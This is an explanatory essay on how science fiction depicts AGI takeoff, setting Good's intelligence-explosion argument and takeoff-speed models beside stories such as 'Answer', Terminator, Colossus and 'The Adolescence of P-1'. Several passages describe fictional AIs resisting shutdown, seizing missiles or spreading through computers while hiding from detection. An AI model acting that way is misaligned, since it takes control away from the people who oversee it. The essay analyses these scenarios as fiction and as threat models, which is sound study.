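# How science fiction depicts the arrival of general artificial intelligence

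## What takeoff means and how to look for it in a story

Science fiction about artificial intelligence often centers on the first appearance of a machine that can think roughly as broadly as a person. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical study, traces the idea of machines that build cleverer machines back to John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution". The stories differ over what sets the machine off, how quickly it gains power and whether anybody sees it coming, and AI researchers disagree about much the same things.

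*Answer* (Brown, 1954) depicts an entire takeoff in about 250 words. Dwar Ev solders a final connection and, while trillions of people watch, throws a switch that joins the computing machines of ninety-six billion planets into one calculator. His companion Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

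General intelligence, as people use the phrase of machines, is the ability of one system to do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a person. The usual abbreviation is AGI, for artificial general intelligence. No agreed test for it exists. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, set out eight definitions in current use. One concerns economically valuable work, another adapts the tests that psychologists give to people, and another asks whether the system can form and pursue goals of its own. A machine could pass one of these and fail the next. (The RAND team had language models do most of the drafting and then checked the result, so their report is more useful as a guide to other people's positions than as an authority in its own right.)

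Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field. Chalmers describes it as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence or to decisive power, meaning that people can no longer stop or reverse what the AI does. In *Answer*, that point comes when the switch is fused.

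### Good's argument

The best-known reason for expecting a takeoff at all comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in these steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
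4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before that proviso. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole passage and the next remark, where Good calls it curious that people so seldom make the point outside science fiction.

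Good's earlier version (Good, 1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably go from there to the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and then to a baby Newton for a little more. Unlike in the later version, people would then have to educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow.

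The loop is generally called recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI improves the AI that makes the next improvement. "Self" is a little misleading, since Good describes a line of descent in which each machine builds its successor. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong defines the term more broadly, to include any process in which a machine's work on increasing its own powers keeps producing gains, even if that work is seizing other people's computers. The term "technological singularity" comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized it in a 1993 essay. He meant the point past which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable.

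Chalmers rewrote the argument so that a critic could see exactly where to attack it. Take the first machine that is more intelligent than its maker, and call the difference δ. Suppose each machine in the line can build a successor that beats it by at least δ. Then after enough generations there will be superintelligence, unless something stops the process. He calls the things that might stop it defeaters, and they include disaster, lack of interest and active prevention. (Dwar Ev's leap is an attempt at active prevention.)

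The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about successors, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers allows that this may be false. There may be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also shrink. In his example, a 10% improvement leads to 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to only about 21%, which would produce a clever machine but not an intelligence explosion.

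Good gives no length of time for any of his steps. Chalmers bases his pace on an added premise, that machines beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Even then he commits only to "within decades" for the last stage, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable and notes that some people say days. A separate argument about speed does produce a date. In a version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, computing speed doubles every two years of work, measured in the researchers' subjective time. Once the researchers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the estimate. Chalmers argues that this speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

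### Duration, shape and number

People who talk about a "fast takeoff" often mean three things at once: the change takes little time, it comes as a jump, and a single system gets ahead of everyone. One of these can happen without the others.

The usual reference for duration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which classifies takeoffs by the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI. In Sarma and colleagues' summary of his classes, a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Others use only two classes. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma 2017), an earlier paper by the RAND report's first author, describes a hard takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days and a soft one as lasting perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between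 them. In ordinary use, "hard" means the same as "fast" and "soft" the same as "slow", so a "slow" takeoff can last anywhere from many months to decades. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale and soft on Sarma's, and a three-week takeoff doesn't clearly fit any class on either scale.

The shape of the change is separate from its speed, because a short takeoff can still follow a continuous curve. Each of Yudkowsky's doublings follows from the last, yet the whole series is over in four years. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would be extremely fast by any historical standard. It counts as "slow" because it is gradual: AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and people can observe the effects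 at each stage. *Answer* has no such stages, because a single switch turns a great many calculators into a god.

Yudkowsky uses "FOOM" for the case in which one project outruns the rest of the world, but the definition of takeoff doesn't require a single project. Sarma deliberately writes of AI "systems" in the plural, and adds in a footnote that the driving force could be a collection of systems with great capabilities in aggregate.

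Sarma's main point, which readers of fiction need more than researchers do, is that takeoff speed is the rate at which the machine's intelligence changes, not the rate at which people see the world change. He attributes the confusion to the word "explosion", which suggests a nuclear chain reaction and therefore sudden upheaval. He also claims, though the distinction doesn't depend on it, that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one if designers have given the systems human values and stable goals, because a vastly more capable system would act with more insight. That claim depends entirely on the systems having those values and goals, and he grants that a soft takeoff may give people time to step in if an early design is flawed.

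The RAND report similarly distinguishes the day a capability first exists, the day people use it widely and the day it changes society. The gaps vary enormously. American factories waited two to four decades for the gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. If an AI improved very quickly inside a laboratory, people outside might see little until someone released it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, distinguishes insiders, the software taking part in an intelligence explosion, from outside observers. It concludes that who perceives the explosion, if anyone does, depends on what has sped up.

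Human characters are nearly always outsiders in this sense. A novelist who follows them can show cities going dark or a voice coming out of a wall, and the reader has to guess from these how intelligent the machine has become and how fast. The two clocks are easiest to confuse when each gain in intelligence is also a physical event. In LessWrong's illustration of an intelligence explosion, for example, an AI takes over computers on the internet, uses them to invent molecular machinery, and uses the machinery to turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer.

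### Six questions for a story

Stories with little else in common become comparable when a reader puts the same questions to each of them.

1. **What triggers the intelligence?** It may be sheer size, a new connection, a machine's redesign of itself, evolution, teaching, or uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. Some authors offer only an awakening, in which a machine becomes conscious or acquires a will that nobody designed.
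2. **Who made it, and did they mean to?** A laboratory may set out to build a mind, or an army may want a better radar network and get a mind as well.
3. **How much time elapses?** The clock starts at the first sign of general intelligence and stops at decisive power, or at the end of the story if power never comes. Years of construction beforehand do not count.
4. **Who notices?** It matters too whether they notice while they can still do something about it.
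5. **Is there one system or many?** Rivals and copies both count as many.
6. **Where do its goals come from?** The makers may have chosen them, or chosen something else and been misunderstood, or the author may not say.

The trigger in *Answer* is the connection of every computer on every populated planet into a single system, which therefore has no possible rival. The makers act deliberately and in public, but they intend to build a calculator that combines the knowledge of all the galaxies, and they clearly do not expect a ruler. The takeoff lasts for one exchange, at most a minute. Everyone is watching, and Dwar Ev understands at once what has happened but cannot stop it. Nobody told the system to defend the switch, and Brown gives no source for its goals.

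The questions also show that the story contains no intelligence explosion, even though its takeoff is as fast as a writer could make it. The machine never designs anything, so the loop Good described never starts. The story also doesn't establish that the machine has general intelligence in any of the senses that Sarma and colleagues list. The machine answers one question and kills one person, and readers must supply the rest, including how a calculator came to control the weather.

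### What a story is evidence of

None of this shows what Brown expected of real computers. He was setting up a last line, and a takeoff spread over thirty years would not have fitted into 250 words or startled anyone. The story appeared that same year in his collection *Angels and Spaceships*, which later came out in paperback. It is therefore good evidence of what an author chose and what a market accepted. To draw conclusions about public belief, one would need evidence from outside the text that many people read the story, that they took it as a picture of where computers were heading and not as a joke about theology, and that the impression lasted.

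Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps. A count of films or books can show that a pattern is common, and that *Answer* is not unusual, at least among the works on the list used. But the pattern may be common only because it sells. Letters, memoirs and testimony can show that a particular scientist or official knew a particular story. It is much harder to show from them that the person would have acted differently without it.

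Surveys come closest to measuring expectations directly, but their results are sensitive to wording even when the respondents are specialists. In a 2023 survey that the RAND report summarises, the median AI researcher's date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Members of the public, who have mostly thought less about the matter, are unlikely to give more consistent answers. Experiments can also test whether a film changes people's answers, by assigning people at random to watch it or not. However, they usually measure opinions shortly after the film, and any effect may fade.

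The record of AI development can help us judge whether the stories were right, which doesn't depend on whether anyone believed them. Good thought it "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Sarma and colleagues go further, crediting it with predictive value for abrupt change because cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy all appeared in fiction first. But they picked these three successes in hindsight and list no failures, which a fair assessment would also have to count.

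## Machines that wake up by growing or connecting

In *Answer*, Dwar Ev only connects existing computers, yet the result has a will that its parts apparently lacked. Many stories follow this pattern. People add parts to a machine, or link machines together, for an ordinary purpose such as better telephone service. When the number of parts or connections passes a threshold that nobody knew about, a mind appears with wishes that nobody designed.

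The AI entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes a mind that arises once a machine is large or connected enough as an emergent phenomenon, meaning a property of a complex whole that none of its parts has alone. The entry treats this as an advance on earlier fiction, in which machines were intelligent without explanation. In A. E. van Vogt's 1945 serial *The World of Ā*, for example, even a portable lie detector apparently has a will. Crossing a threshold of size or connection at least gives a reason for the machine to wake, though a thin one. The encyclopedia's *Internet* entry criticizes routine network stories for relying on "a vague sense" that enough connections could spontaneously produce hostile AIs.

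### One faulty machine on a network

The idea of a mind loose on a home computer network predates the first commercial computer. In *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), every house has a "logic", a screen and keyboard wired to a central store of facts and recordings called the tank. The Computer History Museum places the story in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, where it ran under the author's real name, Will F. Jenkins.

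One logic, Joe, comes off the assembly line on August 3 with a flaw too small for precision gauges to detect, and the flaw makes him capable of long-term planning. The trigger is therefore a manufacturing accident rather than growth or a new connection. But the existing network lets Joe close relays in the tank from one family's apartment, and so change what every other logic does.

The family goes out at noon on Sunday and leaves Joe on. By two o'clock, screens display offers to tell people how to do anything they want. Joe has also blocked the censor circuits, so a man who jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife receives a recipe for an undetectable poison, and a fourteen-year-old gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. At seven the father, tired of the day's excitement, turns Joe off, and the service stops everywhere. The children turn him on again on Monday morning, and a repairman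 takes him away that afternoon, about a day after the episode began.

Everybody notices the new service, but almost nobody realizes that Joe is behind it. Technicians at the tank block the worst answers one at a time. They won't shut the tank down, because it does the computing for every business office and people have forgotten how to live without it. The repairman, who narrates, realizes that only a logic could have worked out such a pattern of relays. He goes to a coin-operated logic, asks where to find the machine that can plan like this, and gets the address.

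A machine trying to survive would probably not have answered. The narrator does wonder whether Joe hid his difference during the factory tests to avoid being scrapped, but nothing Joe does later suggests that he is protecting himself. "He wants to work right," the narrator explains. Joe pursues the goals his makers gave all logics, but he goes further than they thought to forbid, and most of the harm comes from what people ask for.

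### Joining the exchanges

Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" applies Brown's idea to the telephone system. Engineers link the world's exchanges by satellite, and soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings at once. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the journalist John Markoff, who describes a network that "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby" and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

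The takeover lasts less than a day. Everyone hears the telephones, but only a few telephone engineers guess the cause, and by the time they think of turning off the satellites it is too late. Clarke gives the network an infant's goals rather than any malice. It wants to feed and to try out its limbs, which include banks and missiles.

Reference works give different publication dates for the story, which matters a little more than usual because Tim Berners-Lee has named it among his inspirations for the World Wide Web. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives January 1964 in its entry on *Playboy*, January 1965 in its entry on AI, and both in its entry on the internet. The best evidence favors January 1965. The blog post *ffb ray russells fiction anthologies* (2013) reproduces an index of *Playboy*'s own science fiction anthology that credits the story to that month's issue, and a bookseller's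 listing, ABAA's *The Eye & The Beatles Interview & Martin Luther King Interview*, names Clarke among the contributors to the January to March 1965 issues. The earlier date may have come from Clarke himself. His collection *The Wind from the Sun* prints a date under each story, but according to the bibliographic record Author Wars' *The Wind from the Sun*, these dates don't match publication and may show when he wrote the stories.

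### Growing past a threshold

Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which began as a magazine serial in December 1965, gives a number for the size at which a computer wakes up. The authorities on the Moon keep extending their one large computer to handle more jobs. Mannie, the technician who looks after it, reckons that a human brain has about ten billion neurons. By its third year the computer has more than one and a half times as many "neuristors", Heinlein's invented equivalent, and it wakes up.

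In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, only Mannie notices that the computer he calls Mike has woken up, because no one else talks to it as they would to a person. He later tells a few friends. Mike wakes before the novel starts, and the events that follow take well over a year. He starts out liking jokes and needing company, and Heinlein doesn't attribute either trait to design. His friends give him his larger goal, a revolution against the lunar authorities. He doesn't have to fight for the means, because the authorities have already put him in charge of the telephones, the air supply and much else.

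Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, a Japanese novel from 1970, has twelve linked episodes, set over about a year, about the residents of one apartment building who rely on the telephone for information, shopping and private advice. The computers behind the telephones have become so interconnected that they begin to act together, and anonymous voices on the line turn out to know people's secrets. Some residents suspect something, but the network knows enough about each of them to keep them in line. It seems to be trying to keep the population calm and orderly, which is a plausible extension of looking after customers, and by the end most people are content to have it.

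The best-known awakening is that of Skynet, the American defense network in the *Terminator* films, and the first two films describe it differently. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, knows the story only secondhand. He says that the computers were new, powerful and "hooked into everything", that people say they "got smart", and that they decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". In his account, connection triggers the awakening, which happens too fast for anyone to notice.

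In *Terminator 2* (1991), the machine sent back to protect John Connor says that Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and that the military removes human decisions from strategic defense. Skynet then learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29. Its operators notice at once, panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. It takes twenty-five days to go from activation to self-awareness, and then less than a day to gain decisive power. The film doesn't establish when Skynet first shows general intelligence, so it is unclear how much of the twenty-five days counts as takeoff.

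The films also differ over motive. In the first, Reese says the computers saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". That is close to the job they were built for, except that they now treated everyone as an enemy. In the sequel, Skynet acts in self-defense after people attack it.

In Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Wake* (2009), the World Wide Web already contains the beginnings of a mind, which is roused by a disconnection rather than by the usual growth or connection. The Chinese government cuts off a huge part of the internet from the rest to hide a disaster. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* quotes the passage in which the mind, later known as Webmind, registers shock and disorientation at the split. Over some weeks it becomes aware of itself and then of others. Only Caitlin Decter, a blind teenager whose new visual implant happens to show her the structure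 of the Web, notices it, and she teaches it to read. Webmind starts with curiosity and loneliness, and it gets most of its later values from her and from what it reads.

Other writers besides Sawyer also felt that a machine needed more than size to become conscious. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an AI in Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels* (1990) becomes conscious through something like a shattering disappointment. In Roger Zelazny's *Home Is the Hangman* (1975), a robot's self-awareness grows from the guilt of its human operators, who accidentally killed someone with it.

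### Three things in one event

An awakening usually delivers three things together, and they are not the same thing.

- **Consciousness** means that it feels like something to be the machine.
- **General ability** is general intelligence in the AGI sense, which implies nothing about feelings or wishes.
- **Independent goals** are aims that the makers neither chose nor knowingly allowed.

By definition, intelligence, consciousness and desires need not arrive together. A dog is very probably conscious but can't do algebra. Nobody supposes that a chess program wants anything for itself, even though it beats every human player. Fiction tends to obscure these distinctions. According to the Encyclopedia's entry on AI, most writers would require a machine to be self-aware before counting it as an AI. In *Body, Mind, Soul-The 'Cyborg Effect'*, a thesis on AI in science fiction, Lucas (2002) assumes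 that an AI is or inevitably will be conscious. He does so because the writers he studies treat this as true for the purposes of the narrative, regardless of how likely he thinks it is.

A reader can find out what a plot relies on by removing one of the three and asking whether the same events could still happen.

| Work | Consciousness | General ability | Independent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Logic Named Joe" | Not needed | Needed, to work out answers nobody has stored | Barely needed: Joe overdoes his job |
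| "Answer" | Not needed | Barely needed, though the reader assumes it | Needed, to defend the switch |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Not needed | Not needed: an infant with a planet's machinery is enough | Needed, in the form of infant drives |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Needed for the friendship | Needed, to run a revolution | Partly needed: friends supply the main one |
| *Voice Net* | Not needed | Needed, to manage people one at a time | Needed, though they resemble customer service |
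| The first two *Terminator* films | Not needed, despite the dialogue | Needed, to plan and win a war | Needed, though a military mission could supply most of them |
| *Wake* | Needed throughout | Needed as it learns | Needed, for curiosity and attachment |

Some of these judgments are debatable, but consciousness clearly matters less to these stories than the word "awakening" suggests. Only Heinlein and Sawyer need it, Heinlein because the reader has to care what happens to Mike, and Sawyer because the reader has to follow Webmind's experience from inside. Mannie won't argue about whether a machine can "really" be self-aware, and his friendship with Mike doesn't depend on his having a theory, though the book would be sadder if Mike weren't conscious.

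*Terminator 2* makes Skynet's self-awareness the turning point, but Skynet could start the same war without an inner life. If it felt nothing and had a standing order to defend the United States, it couldn't carry out that order once somebody had turned it off. It would therefore have a reason to prevent a shutdown, and it controls the missiles. Calling Skynet self-aware gives the audience a precise moment when a tool becomes an enemy, and it saves the scriptwriters from explaining why a machine would want to live.

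The network in Clarke's *Dial F for Frankenstein* is like a newborn baby, with very little general ability, so it can end human control without being intelligent in the sense that matters for takeoff. It needs drives, and people must already have connected everything important to it. Measuring takeoff from the first sign of general intelligence therefore hardly applies to this story.

### Turing's atomic pile

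Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is a respectable early source for the idea that a quantity can increase smoothly and then produce something new. Turing used the idea when answering an objection he attributed to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do.

Turing first illustrated the objection by comparing the machine to a piano string. Someone injects an idea, and the machine responds a little and then falls quiet, as the string does after the hammer strikes it. He then compared the machine to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) of less than critical size, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical" and give back, on average, less than one idea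 for each idea they receive, while a few are supercritical, and one idea may lead them to a whole theory. He then asked whether someone could make a machine supercritical.

Turing gave no formula, but the arithmetic of a chain reaction is simple. Suppose each idea prompts *k* further ideas on average. A single idea from outside then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas in total, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1. The total is two ideas when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. A very small improvement near this threshold can therefore change how the whole system behaves, even though no part has changed suddenly.

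This supports the stories on one point, which is that gradual additions could produce a sharp change. Heinlein's technicians could add one more bank of memory, much like the last, and get a very different result.

But the comparison gives much less support to the rest of the mechanism. Size matters in a real pile because neutrons are less likely to escape from a larger one before they hit something. This only helps if the pile contains material that releases more neutrons when hit, so no amount of lead will go critical. Similarly, a mind would need parts that already turn one idea into others, and it is far from obvious that telephone exchanges have any. Also, Turing's comparison is about ideas multiplying. A supercritical machine would produce many ideas in response to one it was given, but that doesn't imply it would want anything.

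Turing didn't claim that his analogy between a mind and an atomic pile proved anything, and he didn't expect size alone to be enough. He thought engineers would be able to provide the necessary storage and speed, and that the main problem was programming. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

### Could the internet wake up?

The neuroscientist Christof Koch gave the best-known scientific defense of an awakening in a 2012 book and an interview with Slate. His case concerns only consciousness and has four parts.

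1. What a system is made of doesn't matter. If nerve tissue can be conscious, metal and silicon can be too.
2. What matters is that the system is complex enough and connected in the right way.
3. The internet is extremely complex. Several billion computers, with hundreds of millions of transistors each, make about 10¹⁸ transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in a human brain.
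4. A single computer feels nothing, but neither does a single nerve cell, and a brain full of nerve cells feels pain and sees blue.

Koch concluded that the internet could be conscious "in principle", and that it might already feel like something to be the internet. He added that its architecture is very different from a brain's, and said the possibility did not worry him.

The third step repeats Mannie's argument more than forty years later, with better figures but the same weakness, since the answer depends on what one counts. Mike has about fifteen billion neuristors, more than Mannie's figure of ten billion neurons. By Koch's figure of a hundred billion nerve cells, Mike would have too few to wake up, and he would fall short of Koch's 10¹⁵ synapses by a factor of more than 60,000. Koch's multiplication would also give the same total if no computer in the world were connected to any other,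 so the total can't by itself be evidence about a network. The argument therefore depends on the second step, being connected in the right way, which is the step it supports least.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that the internet could wake up just by growing more connected. He told Slate that it has the right kind of material and connectivity to be the basis of a planetary mind, but that the connections in a brain are organized for particular purposes. Even a chimpanzee's brain, which resembles ours in many ways, lacks some features of a human one. People built the internet for quite different purposes, and Dennett thought it "unlikely in the extreme" that it would have ended up with enough of the same architecture by luck. The physicist Sean Carroll said that the internet may well have the computing capacity of a conscious brain, but that millions of generations of natural selection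 shaped real brains, and he could see nothing similar pushing the internet toward consciousness.

Koch later took a more restrictive view. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019) he argued that conventional digital computers have next to no experience, however intelligently they behave, because of how their circuits are physically organized. On this view, a conscious machine could still be made of any material, but its circuits would have to be organized differently from an ordinary computer's.

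Dennett and Carroll were talking about consciousness, but their objection is stronger when applied to the other two parts of an awakening. Animals get general ability from evolution and then from learning, while artificial neural networks get it from training, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections according to how well it performs. An untrained network produces noise, however large it is. The AI systems of 2026 did become more capable as they grew, but their developers trained them at every size.

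Nobody can call such an awakening impossible. Evolution never selected anyone for algebra, and general ability seems to have come as a by-product of selection for other things, so perhaps it could also come as a by-product of running a telephone system. People constantly adjust networks to make them work better, which is selection of a sort. But evolution tested whole animals against a wide range of problems, and any animal that failed badly enough left no descendants. A telephone network only has to connect calls, and it isn't clear why getting better at that should ever produce a mind that understands banks.

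The aims of such a machine are even harder to explain. Sawyer told Slate that a newly awake internet would have a psychology unlike ours, because it would have no rivals or companions and every reason to expect to live as long as the planet. He also thought people should be afraid, since beyond some tipping point they could do nothing about it. From this we can infer what such a mind might believe about its position, but not what, if anything, it would want.

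The seven stories handle this difficulty with very different degrees of care, and Leinster handles it best. His Joe has a tank full of human knowledge and a purpose that the factory gave him, so the accident only has to supply the ability to plan. Sawyer gives Webmind a teacher. *Terminator 2* gives Skynet twenty-five days of learning, whereas the first film relied only on wiring. Skynet is also a defense computer, so it was at least built to fight something. Brown supplies none of these things, but his story is a joke and does not need them.

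Clarke's comparison with a baby assumes that the network would want things as a baby does, but doesn't explain why it would. A human baby wants food because wanting food helped its ancestors survive, and a telephone exchange has no such ancestors. Koch also compared the internet to a newborn but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that because the internet did not evolve under threat, it may have none of our survival instincts, and that at first it would be "utterly naive to the world".

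## Machines that redesign themselves

In some stories, a machine such as a telephone exchange becomes conscious by chance. In others, people design a more intelligent machine, and before long machines do the designing. This is the loop of recursive self-improvement that Good described in 1965, but a storyteller has to decide what the machine works on and how long the work takes.

A machine can improve its code, its hardware, its knowledge or its access to other computers. Only the first two are strictly redesign, but writers move freely between all four. The obstacles differ for each. For example, a program may be able to rewrite itself instantly, but a new processor normally has to be made in a factory.

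In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), machines have been able to think for decades by the year 2538, and they do research alongside the few humans who are still interested. When aliens attack, the machines build a new machine, F-1, in a day and load it with the results of seven centuries of science. F-1 then burns out its own generators building F-2 while the others watch. F-2 says that repairing F-1 is "not worth it, my type is better," and breaks it down into atoms.

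The aliens kill everyone on Earth except two scientists. F-2 spends the next day building a power plant nearly five hundred feet high, and uses it to create a being of pure force. The being attacks F-2, which destroys it with a stronger beam from the plant and creates another. The second being appears at sunrise, about two days after work on F-1 began, and sends the aliens home.

Campbell's machines still need some help from people. F-1 gets its new source of energy from a scientist's daydream about why an electron never falls into a proton. It says that logic could not have made this step, though the logic works perfectly in reverse. The being of force also begins as a human suggestion. F-2 tells the story 125,000 years later, when there are millions of these beings, and mentions nothing better than them. Campbell never explains why the improvement stopped, though his title implies that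 it would.

### How long each round takes

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how long each round takes compared with the one before. Suppose a machine's ability doubles each round and the first doubling takes a year.

If a machine's ability first doubles in a year and every later doubling takes half as long as the last, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two. The tenth doubling takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation about computing speed uses the same series, but starts at two years. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, and ability rises about a thousandfold every ten years. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth slows. If each takes twice as long as the last, the same thousandfold rise takes 1,023 years.

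One equation covers all of these cases:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ

Here *I* is the machine's ability, *t* is time, *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* measures how strongly ability affects the rate of further improvement. This *k* is an exponent, unlike the *k* in the arithmetic of Turing's pile, but the critical value of both is 1. Doubling *I* makes improvement 2ᵏ times faster, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement. Each doubling therefore takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before.

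| *k* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | half as long as the last | just under 2 years | runs away at 2 years |
| 1.1 | about 7% less time | 7.5 years | runs away at about 15 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 0.9 | about 7% more time | 14 years | growth that keeps slowing in proportion |
| 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years | the same amount added every year |

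An exponent slightly above 1 eventually makes growth run away, but it makes little difference at first. A machine becomes a thousand times more able in seven and a half years if *k* is 1.1, ten years if it is 1, and fourteen years if it is 0.9. Someone watching the first few doublings would have trouble telling which curve the machine was on.

The equation is crude in other ways. Nothing real becomes infinite, so "runs away" means only that growth accelerates until something outside the equation limits it. Ability also has no agreed unit, and *k* need not stay the same. A machine might get high returns while it is catching up with people and low ones afterwards, or do well at mathematics and badly at engineering. A low *k* doesn't produce a ceiling either, since growth with *k* below 1 continues for ever, only more slowly. No single value of *k* fits Campbell's three machines in two days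 followed by nothing new for 125,000 years.

Most of the other writers describe a pace but not the curve behind it, so assigning them a value of *k* involves some guesswork, though the least for Vinge.

### Knowledge and other people's computers

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) opens with a small team of humans who have found a five-billion-year-old archive. They spend about a year following its recipes for what to build and which programs to run. Their network becomes something greater than human almost without their noticing. Vinge writes that for this newborn mind each hour was longer than all the time before, and soon afterwards that each second was as long as all the time before.

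Taken literally, that means its total experience doubles in an hour, and later in a second. If ability grows even roughly as fast as experience, *k* is well above 1. The mind then realizes that some of the humans are escaping with something dangerous to it, and rushes its plans. Within ten seconds it changes more than human civilization did in ten thousand years, which would be a speed-up of about thirty billion times. Physical construction still takes "minutes and hours", which Vinge calls an enormous stretch of time.

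The mind does very little research, however, because it existed before, until something destroyed it, and the recipes restore what it used to know. This is closer to unpacking a superintelligence than to designing one, so it involves no failed experiments or wrong theories. People still have to do the unpacking, and some of them suspect what they have done and get a ship full of sleeping children away in time.

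The computers in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) mainly improve their knowledge. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the machine that Charles Forbin helps create as the coordinator of all Western defenses, with a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. Once running, Colossus processes data more than a hundred times faster than Forbin's team expected, according to the novel's publisher, Orion Books. It asks for a link to Guardian, and the two are soon exchanging scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too quickly for either government to follow, according to the encyclopedia article *Colossus (novel)*. SFFWorld's review mentions only new mathematics, which is easier to believe because a sealed computer could prove theorems without observations but would need them to test a new theory of physics.

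The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) shows the computers learning soon after they first make contact. They start with simple sums, move on to advanced calculus and end with a language that only they understand. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide for aspiring machine villains, puts their pace at five years of Caltech in fifteen seconds, which is about ten million times as fast as a student.

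This learning matters less to the takeover than it seems to. The American government gives Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear missiles at the outset, so it has decisive power before anyone knows how intelligent it is. When the governments cut the link, Colossus launches missiles until they restore it, and it doesn't need advanced calculus to do this. Better hardware comes later and much more slowly. In the novel, people have to build the more advanced computer that Colossus orders on the Isle of Wight.

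In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a Canadian student named Gregory Burgess writes a program to break into computers over telephone lines. The program starts with almost nothing and has to take what it needs. Burgess gives it something like hunger for storage space and fear of discovery. He believes it has failed, but it keeps spreading and rewriting itself, and about three years later it contacts him at work.

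Access to computers matters most here, and it probably grows the way an infection does. If each captured computer leads to new ones at a steady rate, the spread is exponential, and *k* is 1. Even fairly slow exponential growth can be alarming. One computer becomes ten thousand in a little over thirteen doublings, which would take about three years at one doubling every twelve weeks. But the growth has to slow as P-1 runs out of computers it can reach, and every new one raises the risk of detection. P-1 therefore takes an interest in Crysto, an experimental memory with far greater capacity, which people have to develop for it.

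### A better body

Hardware is central to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002. The programmer Lawrence has built a series of computers that obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids them to harm a human or let one come to harm. A chip company, ChipTec, offers to build a much larger one. The company has discovered the "Correlation Effect", which lets chips signal to one another instantly without wires.

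For most of the chapter in Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, manufacturing limits how fast the project moves. Lawrence wants ten million processors, and ChipTec makes forty thousand a day at its peak, so the order would take 250 days at full speed. The whole job takes eleven months and four days and costs $126 million. For the next month or so, the machine, Prime Intellect, appears on television, and its owners start to wonder what it is for.

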